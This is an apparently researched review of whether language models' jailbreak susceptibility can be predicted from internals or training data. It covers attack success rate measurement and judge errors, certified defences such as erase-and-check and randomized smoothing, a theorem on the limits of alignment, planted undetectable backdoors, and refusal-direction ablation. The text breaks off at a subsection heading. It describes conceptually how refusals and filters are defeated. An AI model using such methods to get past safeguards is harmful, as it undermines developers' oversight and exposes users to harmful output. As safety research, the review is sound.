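# Can jailbreak susceptibility be predicted from model internals or training data alone?

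## What jailbreak susceptibility is and what it would mean to predict it

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. It often combines a plainly stated harmful request with a technique for avoiding refusal, such as a role-play, a translation into a language the model handles badly, or a string of odd characters at the end. Jailbreaks that share a technique form an attack family. A model's susceptibility is how easily jailbreaks succeed against it, and researchers usually measure this by attacking the model and counting the successes. Such testing is expensive and cannot show that no other attack would work. Researchers have therefore also looked for signs of susceptibility in a model's training data, in the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and in small samples of its answers.

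### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Developers then train it to behave. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer polite refusals over recipes for poison, the model becomes likely to refuse requests for such recipes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, call the method well established, but add that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to refuse them, but attackers keep finding new ones.

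Training of this sort makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. A second language model scored the answers. It found no harmful ones when they took one answer per request, but when they took 100 per request at a default randomness setting, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The true figure may well be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent and scoring 100 answers per request gives the scorer many chances to be wrong. Still, a single refusal was weak evidence of what the model would do if someone asked again.

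Companies also put filters around a model, which are separate classifiers that can block a prompt or an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* links recent progress at several companies partly to extra layers like these. A jailbreak has to get past all of them, so a well-defended product may contain a model that is easy to break on its own. An estimate of susceptibility based only on the model's internals therefore applies to the model and may not hold for the product.

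### Red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means testing a model by having people or programs search for attacks that work. The result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts in a given set that a judge marks as successful. The judge can be a search for refusal phrases, a second language model with instructions for scoring harmful outputs, or a person. In many studies, testers make K attempts at each harmful request, and the ASR is the share of requests for which the judge flags at least one of the K answers.

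ASR changes when testers change things unrelated to the model, such as the set of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 31% without any jailbreak, and Vicuna 7B, another small model, had 52%. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The high rates partly reflect prompts like these, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of its provider's policy.

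The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three small models, and translated the answers back. The attack's ASR was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

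*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels. On 330 answers with no outright refusals, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench had a precision of 64.7%, so people labeled more than a third of its reported successes as failures. The best of the six, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one, wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Judge errors can also differ between models, which makes them more damaging. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured ASRs can be 60% and 46%.

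Measured susceptibility also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. The same researchers re-examined an earlier comparison in which one attack had scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison gave little evidence of which attack was better.

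Some testers report how much effort a jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute found that an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. The institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it has tested. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the effort in dollars. Of four leading models, testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

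### Three quantities with one name

Jailbreak susceptibility can mean any of three things, and a method that predicts one can be useless for predicting the others.

The most familiar measure is average attack success rate (ASR) on a fixed attack set. It suits comparisons because every model is tested on the same prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of roughly this kind, built from five sets of test questions. Answering harmless requests also raises a model's score, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Open contests provide a related measure, but there people adapt their attacks as they go. In the November 2026 contest on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least resistant.

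Worst-case robustness depends on whether any input in a stated set makes the model fail, even one that nobody has found. The set might be every prompt that an attacker could make by adding up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a given request. The model fails on that request if a single prompt in the set works, however rare or hard to find, so a model with an average ASR of 0.3% can have a worst-case robustness of zero.

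The third quantity is the chance of at least one failure over many uses, which is what a company with millions of users has to live with. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it aggregate risk. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. To get the aggregate risk, multiply together the chances that each prompt does not fail and subtract the result from 1. If every attempt has the same chance p of failing and the attempts are independent, the risk over n attempts is

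1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 attempts, about 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and above 99% over 5,000. By the same formula, an attacker in the Gray Swan contest would have better than even odds of at least one success after six attempts on the weakest model and after 231 on the strongest. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and real attempts are neither. Only 1,179 of the contest's 4,508 participants jailbroke any model, so skill mattered, and the formula is only a rough guide to any one attacker's results.

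Average ASR does not determine this third quantity, even for a fixed number of attempts. Two models could both fail on 1% of attempts, but in different ways. On the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time. On the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at every request, the first model will have answered about 63% of the requests at least once, and the second only 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar in real models. As they raised the randomness setting on two Llama 2 models, the average ASR for single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

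### What a failed attack shows

If an attack search breaks 8 of 100 requests, worst-case robustness on those requests is at most 92%. It could be much lower, because the search may have missed attacks on the other 92. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given prompt changes the system's decision. For example, a certificate could prove that no swap of two tokens gets a harmful prompt past a filter. If researchers can certify 40 of the 100 requests, robustness within that distance is at least 40%, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

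The upper bound can be very loose. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B behind a filter that screens out odd-looking text. When they tuned the attack on the bare model, the ASR was 8%. When they tuned it on the model and filter together for the same number of steps, the ASR was 88%, and with five times as many steps it reached 99.3%. The defended system's apparent robustness fell from 92% to under 1% only because the attack changed. The judge looked for refusal phrases, so the exact percentages may be off, but this is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Against defences that scramble the prompt at random, the same attack still left apparent robustness above 60%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find without removing them, so they turn to certificates.

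A clean result on a fixed test set has a similar weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. Passing all 520 therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the higher failure rate by 0.77, which is barely evidence. The same kind of test works well for common failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, passing 138 prompts without a failure is enough to halve the odds. Kaur's calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, so test sets with many near-duplicates will provide weaker evidence.

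*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as an open problem how to determine whether an evaluation has found all, or even most, of a system's vulnerabilities. A model that does not misbehave in a test may be unable to, or the test may have been too weak to bring the behaviour out. Testers cannot try every input, because even with the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model from 2019, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. One possible remedy is to study a model's internal mechanisms instead of its behaviour. Reuel and colleagues described this approach in 2024 as largely untested in practice and warned that any interpretation of a model's internals has to simplify them.

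### Looking inside a model, and scoring a prediction

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer computes new vectors of numbers from those the previous layer produced, and these vectors are the model's activations. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Two prompts that look alike to a reader can produce clearly different activations, which is why researchers hope to use activations to predict jailbreak susceptibility.

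The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. Researchers might record the activations for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, train a probe to tell them apart, and then use it to score new prompts. The UK AI Security Institute has used probes to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

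Researchers often check such scores with two statistics, AUROC and rank correlation. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two attacks that worked score 0.9 and 0.4, and two that failed score 0.6 and 0.1. The successful attack has the higher score in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If a method ranks four models by ASR and gets the order right except for swapping the last two, the Spearman correlation, a common version, is 0.8. Both statistics measure only order, so a method could rank forty models perfectly and still be wrong about every model's ASR by a factor of ten.

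### What to ask of a predictor

Who can make a prediction depends on the inputs it uses. Reading activations requires access to the model's weights, and examining training data requires the developer's cooperation, but anyone with an account can collect a few of the model's answers.

It matters even more whether the method also needs attack prompts as input. Many methods that read a model's internals do so while the model is processing jailbreaks. Someone still had to write or find those jailbreaks, and the method may miss attack families that the collection lacks. Such a method can reduce the work of red-teaming, but it still depends on it.

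It also matters whether a method predicts average ASR or worst-case robustness. Kaur points out that a measured failure rate depends on the model and also on how testers search for failures, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the sampling procedure. A predictor that uses only information about the model can therefore forecast average ASR only if those other factors stay the same. Worst-case robustness doesn't depend on the testers' skill, so it is a more natural target for such a predictor, but its true value is unknown for most systems, which leaves little to check predictions against.

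Researchers usually check the prediction against a measured ASR, which reflects the faults of the attack set and the judge used to produce it. If the judge only looked for refusal phrases, for example, a predictor could closely match the measured ASR just by predicting how often each model uses those phrases.

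## Certified bounds on how many tokens an attacker must change

A certificate is a proven lower bound on worst-case robustness, and computing one requires no jailbreaks. Researchers start with a list of plainly harmful requests and a detector that labels each prompt harmful or safe. They prove that the detector, or a modified version of it, will still label a request harmful after an attacker adds or replaces a limited number of tokens. The largest number for which the proof holds is the certified radius.

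Chen and colleagues needed certificates mainly for randomized defences. Across three small models, their attack cut the robustness of four deterministic defences to between 0% and 2%, but three defences that randomly scramble each prompt kept a measured robustness of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues call these higher figures loose. In one of their examples, a harmful request followed by a plain sentence telling the model not to answer got past a randomized detector, so the attack had missed some failures.

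### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier certificate in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, using a procedure called erase-and-check. A detector checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. The procedure blocks the prompt if the detector labels any of these versions harmful.

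The proof takes two sentences. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. So if the detector catches the original, the procedure catches every attack of this kind, whatever the added tokens are. In symbols, for a request P and any added string a of at most d tokens,

Pr[erase-and-check flags P + a] ≥ Pr[detector flags P]

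The certified detection rate is therefore the detector's accuracy on plain requests. With Llama 2 as the detector, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller language model they trained for the task, they certified all 120 requests they had held back for testing.

False alarms limit how large d can be. Each shortened version gives the detector another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake, and some harmless prompts, such as "How do I build a bomb shelter?", look harmful without their last word. With d set to 20, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But these were simple prompts written by ChatGPT, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie, so real users would probably set off more false alarms.

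Computing time is a bigger problem when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a 40-token prompt, erasing up to 20 tokens from the end takes 21 checks, while erasing every set of up to six tokens takes about 4.6 million. On safe prompts that averaged about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28.11 seconds to cover six. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the prompts from one well-known attack in under 0.03 seconds each, but there is no guarantee, because the detector may skip the version that contains only the original request.

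### Averaging over scrambled copies

Chen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, a method from image recognition. They make many copies of a prompt and hide each token in each copy independently with probability β. A second model fills in the gaps, and the detector labels each repaired copy. The smoothed score is the share of copies the detector labels harmful, and the system blocks the prompt if this score reaches a threshold τ.

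Scrambling helps because it also hides the attacker's tokens. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, a copy hides all d of them, and it is then identical to a copy of the original prompt with the same tokens hidden. In the remaining share of copies, 1 − βᵈ, at least one of the attacker's tokens is visible. The worst that can happen is that the detector changes its label from harmful to safe on all of these. If the original prompt had a score of p, the altered prompt's score is therefore at least

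p − (1 − βᵈ)

For example, let β be 0.9 and p be 0.95. After one replacement, the score is at least 0.85. After five, it is at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.54. After six, the bound is about 0.48, so with a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is 5.

The detector in this example sees only a tenth of the text, which limits how high it can score. The harmful requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens, so a typical copy would show one or two of them, and nearly one copy in five would show none. Chen and colleagues show that if a request stops being harmful once K particular tokens are gone, a share βᴷ of the copies will lack all K, so a detector that depends on those tokens can score at most 1 − βᴷ. They read 50 AdvBench requests and estimated that K averages about 3. With β at 0.9, that limits the score to about 27%, well below 0.95.

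Hiding fewer tokens lets the detector read the request but weakens the guarantee. With β at 0.1, even a perfect score on the original prompt guarantees a score of only 10% after one token is replaced, 1% after two and 0.1% after three, so a threshold of 0.5 would certify nothing. The trade-off is much less severe for images, where certificates can be useful even when the smoothed score is only 0.6, because two slightly different images look alike under heavy noise, while scrambled copies of two prompts that differ by a few tokens are easy to tell apart.

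### The bound as a packing problem

The same argument works for other ways of scrambling a prompt, but the arithmetic gets harder. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the attacker's version and z a scrambled copy. The detector's output f(z) runs from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, and p(z|x) is the probability that scrambling x produces z. The smoothed score is

g(x) = Σ f(z) p(z|x)

with the sum taken over all possible copies. The problem is to find the smallest value of g(x′) over every x′ that differs from x in at most d tokens. If that value is at least τ, the prompt has a certificate for d replacements.

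Solving this exactly would mean trying every x′ on a large neural network. Chen and colleagues instead ignore everything about the detector except its score on the original prompt, p_A = g(x). They ask how low the score on x′ could be for any detector f′ with the same score on x:

minimize Σ f′(z) p(z|x′), subject to Σ f′(z) p(z|x) = p_A

This is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone chooses how much of each item to put in a bag. Each copy z is an item with weight p(z|x) and value p(z|x′), and f′(z) is the fraction of it that goes in. The aim is to pack a total weight of exactly p_A with the lowest possible total value. The best strategy is to pack the items with the lowest value per unit of weight first.

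With masking, there are only two kinds of item. Copies that show at least one of the original tokens that the attacker replaced can never come from x′, so they have no value, and their total weight is 1 − βᵈ. All other copies are equally likely under both prompts, so their value equals their weight. In the example with five replacements, the copies with no value fill 0.41 of the bag, and the other kind must fill the remaining 0.54. This gives the same bound as before. No better bound is possible from p_A alone, because some possible detector would score that low.

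If the detector can only answer yes or no, each item must be packed whole or left out, as in a 0-1 knapsack problem. The bound is never weaker than the fractional one and can be much stronger. Suppose scrambling can produce only two copies, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 for the original prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 for the attacker's version, and sampling shows a score of at least 0.7 on the original. The fractional method packs all of the first copy and a quarter of the second, for a bound of 0.325. But a yes-or-no detector can only score 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1 on the original prompt, so it must label both copies harmful, and the attacker's version also scores 1.

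Real prompts have so many possible copies that the 0-1 version is generally impractical. Chen and colleagues computed all their reported radii with the fractional version, after grouping copies with the same ratio of value to weight.

They also studied a defence that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them. An unfamiliar token in a copy may then be the attacker's or noise, so more copies could have come from either prompt. For the same p_A and any realistic β, this gives a radius at least as large as masking does. For example, with β at 0.25 and p_A at 0.93754, the radius is 2 instead of 1. The advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is already small at about 50,000 tokens. Random replacement also makes the copies harder for the model to repair, since nothing marks which tokens are wrong, and this can lower p_A enough to cancel the gain.

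### How large the radii are

Chen and colleagues computed certificates for 50 AdvBench requests, using a million scrambled copies of each. Their detectors were ordinary language models instructed to label requests. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere and β was 0.1, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 with random replacement and 2.00 with masking. The averages were 1.54 and 1.82 for a Llama 3 8B detector, and both were about 1 for Vicuna 7B. Heavier masking reduced the radius, as expected from the cap on the score, and at a β of 0.9 the average for Llama 3 8B with masking fell to 0.12.

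These figures depend on a very low threshold, 0.000046. At that level, the system blocks a prompt if the detector flags even one scrambled copy in about 22,000. Erase-and-check has a similar rule, since a single flagged version is enough to block a prompt. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the average radius across three of their detectors with higher thresholds, it soon reached zero:

| Threshold | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
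|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

To choose the threshold, they took harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and made 100,000 scrambled copies of each. The detector flagged none of the copies, which puts the false-alarm rate for each prompt below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. But they used the same prompts to set the threshold and to check it, so the false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts is unknown.

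The low threshold would also make the system very slow. A certificate guarantees only that the detector will flag at least about one in 22,000 copies of the altered prompt. At that rate, the system would have to check about 50,000 copies of every incoming prompt to have a 90% chance of seeing a flagged one. Computing the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs.

For attacks that add text to the end of a request, Chen and colleagues used a different set-up. They left the first ten tokens of each request unchanged, added 20 repetitions of a padding string, and scrambled everything after the tenth token with β at 0.25. The Llama 3 8B detector's average radius was 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. These radii are larger mainly because the attacker cannot change the first ten tokens, which make up more than half of a typical AdvBench request. The radius counts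 replaced tokens within the padded text, so 6.41 does not mean that the detector would withstand any six tokens added to the end of a request, and the attacks in the same study added 20 tokens.

More scrambling raises the radius in this set-up, to 11.47 at a β of 0.5 and to infinity at a β of 1, where the detector gets no information from the text after the tenth token. Chen and colleagues warn that such large radii can mislead. A short addition, such as an instruction not to answer, can change what a request means, and a detector that ignores the addition will sometimes block harmless prompts.

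### What the proof covers

A certified radius of about 2 tokens is small, but it could hardly be much larger for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimate that an AdvBench request stays harmful under an average of 2.12 arbitrary token replacements, since one more can remove the harmful meaning. Counting changed tokens is a limited way to measure changes in meaning, because a few replacements can make a dangerous request innocent, while a complete rewording can leave it just as dangerous. The certificate covers only changes to a few tokens, although attackers are far more interested in rewordings that keep the request dangerous.

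On longer prompts, the certificates fall well short of what seems possible. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, their estimate of how many tokens could be replaced while leaving it harmful rose to 14.6, but the average certified radius rose only to 6.62 with random replacement and a β of 0.25. They calculate that no certificate of this type could exceed 7.96 in those conditions, so better packing arithmetic would not help much. Most of the gap therefore comes from scrambling all tokens equally, which hides important words as often as unimportant ones.

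The proof also doesn't cover insertions, deletions or long attacks in natural language. Smoothing can even make a model more vulnerable to these long attacks. Against one that uses natural-looking text, Vicuna refused 66% of requests without a defence but only 16% with smoothing that replaced tokens at random. The certified radius did not predict this drop, though some of it may come from garbled answers, because the judge in this test checked only for refusal phrases.

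The proof also applies only to a detector, not to the answers of the model behind it. In principle, Chen and colleagues' formula would cover those answers too if a judge of each answer's safety replaced the detector. But with masking at a β of 0.25 and two replaced tokens, it could guarantee at most a 6.25% chance of a safe answer, which is useless for a model that people rely on. A tiny guaranteed score can still be enough for a detector, because its operator can set a tiny threshold.

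The radius also depends on the model that repairs the altered text. With masking and the same Llama 3 8B detector, the average radius was 1.82 when a model built for repairing text filled the gaps, 2.76 when GPT-4o did, and zero when Vicuna or Llama 3 did. The GPT-4o figure is higher than the human estimate of 2.12, which can happen because GPT-4o sometimes fills in a harmful request from context even after the key words are gone. Using certified radii to rank language models by susceptibility would therefore partly rank the repair models.

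Unlike most predictors, a certificate needs no attack prompts, and it covers the worst case instead of an average over known attacks. But it applies to a system built to make the proof work, and it does not estimate how often role-play or translation attacks would succeed against the underlying model. Chen and colleagues conclude that their bounds should "complement, rather than replace, red teaming".

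### Newer certificates

Work since late 2025 has mostly focused on better ways to scramble the text. *CluCERT* (2025) makes copies of the text, replaces randomly chosen words in each with others of similar meaning so that the copies stay readable, and takes the label that most copies receive. This should help when a detector has too little of the text to work with, but the guarantee still covers changes to only a few words.

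*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) always keeps the tokens that give a prompt its structure, because models break down without them, and keeps a random sample of the rest in each copy. The method stops the model from attending to the other tokens instead of deleting them, so the kept tokens stay in their original positions. If an attacker changes a token that is always kept, the change appears in every copy, so averaging protects only the tokens that the method samples. If a prompt has 40 such tokens and each copy keeps four, a copy will miss all of five altered tokens about 57% of the time, close to the 59% in the earlier example, where each token had a 90% chance of being hidden. Proofs that cover several altered tokens therefore still require the model to judge a prompt from a small part of it.

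*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also offers a guarantee on the probability that its defence succeeds, and reports good results against attacks adapted to it. As with any certificate, the guarantee's value depends on which attacker changes the proof covers.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies models against random changes such as typing errors and different formatting. These certificates do not bound susceptibility to jailbreaks, because an attacker looks for the worst change instead of a typical one. But Zhou and colleagues also identify a weakness that all smoothing shares. A smoothed model performs only as well as the original model does, on average, on scrambled text, so averaging a detector's labels will not help if the detector is poor at reading such text.

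In the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) proves a more general inequality for rules that always give the same decision on the same input. A rule's vulnerability is at most 1 minus the expected probability that its decision stays the same after a small change to the input. If decisions stay the same 90% of the time, vulnerability is at most 10%. The proof covers only what Maloyan calls localized attacks. For other attacks, the thesis relies on a model fitted to test results.

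### What anyone could prove about a model

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour a model has a non-zero probability of showing, there is a prompt that can bring it out. Under those assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it cannot make the model safe against prompts of every length.

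The proof treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved source has a weight w, which may be tiny but is not zero. Wolf and colleagues assume that this source behaves badly whatever the prompt is. They also assume that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence from the ill-behaved one provides, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence D about which source wrote it. They score behaviour from −1 to 1. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score to within ε of the ill-behaved source's level or lower, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

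(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / D

The bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which is discouraging for developers. If D is 5, making the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the bound. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and D is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives a length of one to seven sentences, even though an ln(1/w) of 18 means a weight of only about one in 66 million. Sampling n answers and keeping the best-behaved one does not remove the problem, because it only adds ln n to the numerator.

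When they tested Llama 2 13B, its behaviour changed after a few sentences, about as the theory predicted. But they could not isolate the two sources inside the model, so they used a copy trained to misbehave as a stand-in for the ill-behaved source. They tested disagreeableness and anti-immigration statements, which are quite different from giving instructions for a weapon.

The result does not settle what is true of ordinary models, because it depends heavily on the assumptions about the two sources. A non-zero probability is a very weak condition, since language models give nearly every string some tiny probability. A model might produce a harmful answer once in a billion tries by accident, without containing anything like a source that misbehaves consistently, and the theorem would not apply to it. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how far real models divide up in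 this way. Their main theorem also covers only the model itself, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer. The theorem does not conflict with the certificates above, because a prompt several sentences long is far outside a radius of two tokens.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can build a classifier with a hidden weakness that lets anyone with a secret key change its decision on any input by altering the input slightly. For any classifier, the developer can plant the weakness so that an outsider who can only run the model has no practical way to find any input on which it differs from the honest version. For some simple types of network, even an outsider with the full weights and training data cannot tell the two apart. The method can also produce a classifier that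 looks robust to small changes even though every input has a small change that defeats it.

These proofs depend on two unproven cryptographic assumptions. The proof that a weakness can be planted in any classifier assumes that a secure digital signature scheme exists. The proof that the weakness can be hidden from someone who can read the weights assumes that no fast algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. If one signature scheme were broken, the first construction could use another, but a fast algorithm for those mathematical problems would invalidate the second proof.

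Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is about weaknesses that someone planted on purpose, and it rules out only an inspection method that works on every possible model. Most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that are by-products of ordinary training and that nobody designed to be hard to find. The result for fully visible weights also covers only networks much simpler than a language model. It therefore leaves open whether activations or training data can reveal how easily a normal model can be jailbroken. Smoothing certificates also remain valid, because their proof assumes the worst detector that fits the measured score. Within the certified radius, the proof holds even for a detector with a planted weakness.

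## Refusal directions as a measure of how fragile a model's refusals are

A certificate applies to a detector that someone adds to a model. To learn how fragile the model's own refusals are, researchers often look for a refusal direction, which is a direction in activation space along which refused and answered prompts differ and which influences whether the model refuses. If refusal depends on such a direction, the direction's geometry might show how easily an attacker could switch refusal off.

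### Computing a refusal direction

Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and average each set's activations at one layer. They then subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean.

Suppose a layer computed only two numbers per token. Two harmful prompts have activations of (4, 6) and (6, 6), so their mean is (5, 6). Two harmless prompts have activations of (1, 2) and (3, 2), so their mean is (2, 2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

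A prompt's projection onto this direction is how far its activations extend along the direction. The harmful prompt at (4, 6) has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. The other harmful prompt has a projection of 8.4, and the harmless ones have projections of 2.2 and 3.4. Researchers can also edit the activations. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless prompt at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 6), the same point as one of the harmful prompts. Subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 6) removes the direction from that prompt's activations, leaving (−0.32, 0.24), which has a projection of zero.

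In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tried removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

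One direction largely controlled refusal in these models, which are now old. Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They were also unsure what the direction represents, since it could be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### More than one direction

The experiments showed that a single direction was enough to control refusal, but other directions might also control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by optimization instead of subtraction. They looked for directions that made a model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added, while changing its other answers as little as possible.

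Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In two dimensions, a cone of this kind is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows, and every arrow inside it is a mix of those two. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and measured the attack success rate when they removed each one.

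However, the measured number of dimensions depends on how much failure a researcher accepts, because more of the directions in a cone work poorly as it gains dimensions. A better search might also find more dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, but this may only be because they represent each token with more numbers (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one).

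Perpendicular directions are also not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one often became weaker in later layers. They searched for directions that don't affect each other in this way and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the direction from the simple subtraction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to treat each direction as a separate mechanism. It reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

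Refusal also depends on whether the model represents a request as harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Researchers compute both directions with the same subtraction, but they compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are similar around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular in the late layers, so a prompt can activate one without the other.

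Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal directions during successful jailbreaks from three attack families. Role-play prompts activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harmfulness direction but activated the refusal direction. This is a problem for any measure based on the refusal direction alone, because the PAIR prompts activated it and still worked.

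The harmfulness signal returned while the model was answering. Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, it was strong for the role-play and PAIR attacks and weaker for the code attack. A model can therefore continue writing a harmful answer even when the harmfulness signal is present.

Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful prompts would activate both directions together. This cut the average attack success rate across four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The result suggests that the geometry matters for prompt attacks, but the training also included examples of refusals, which probably account for some of the improvement.

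### Does simple geometry mean weak refusals?

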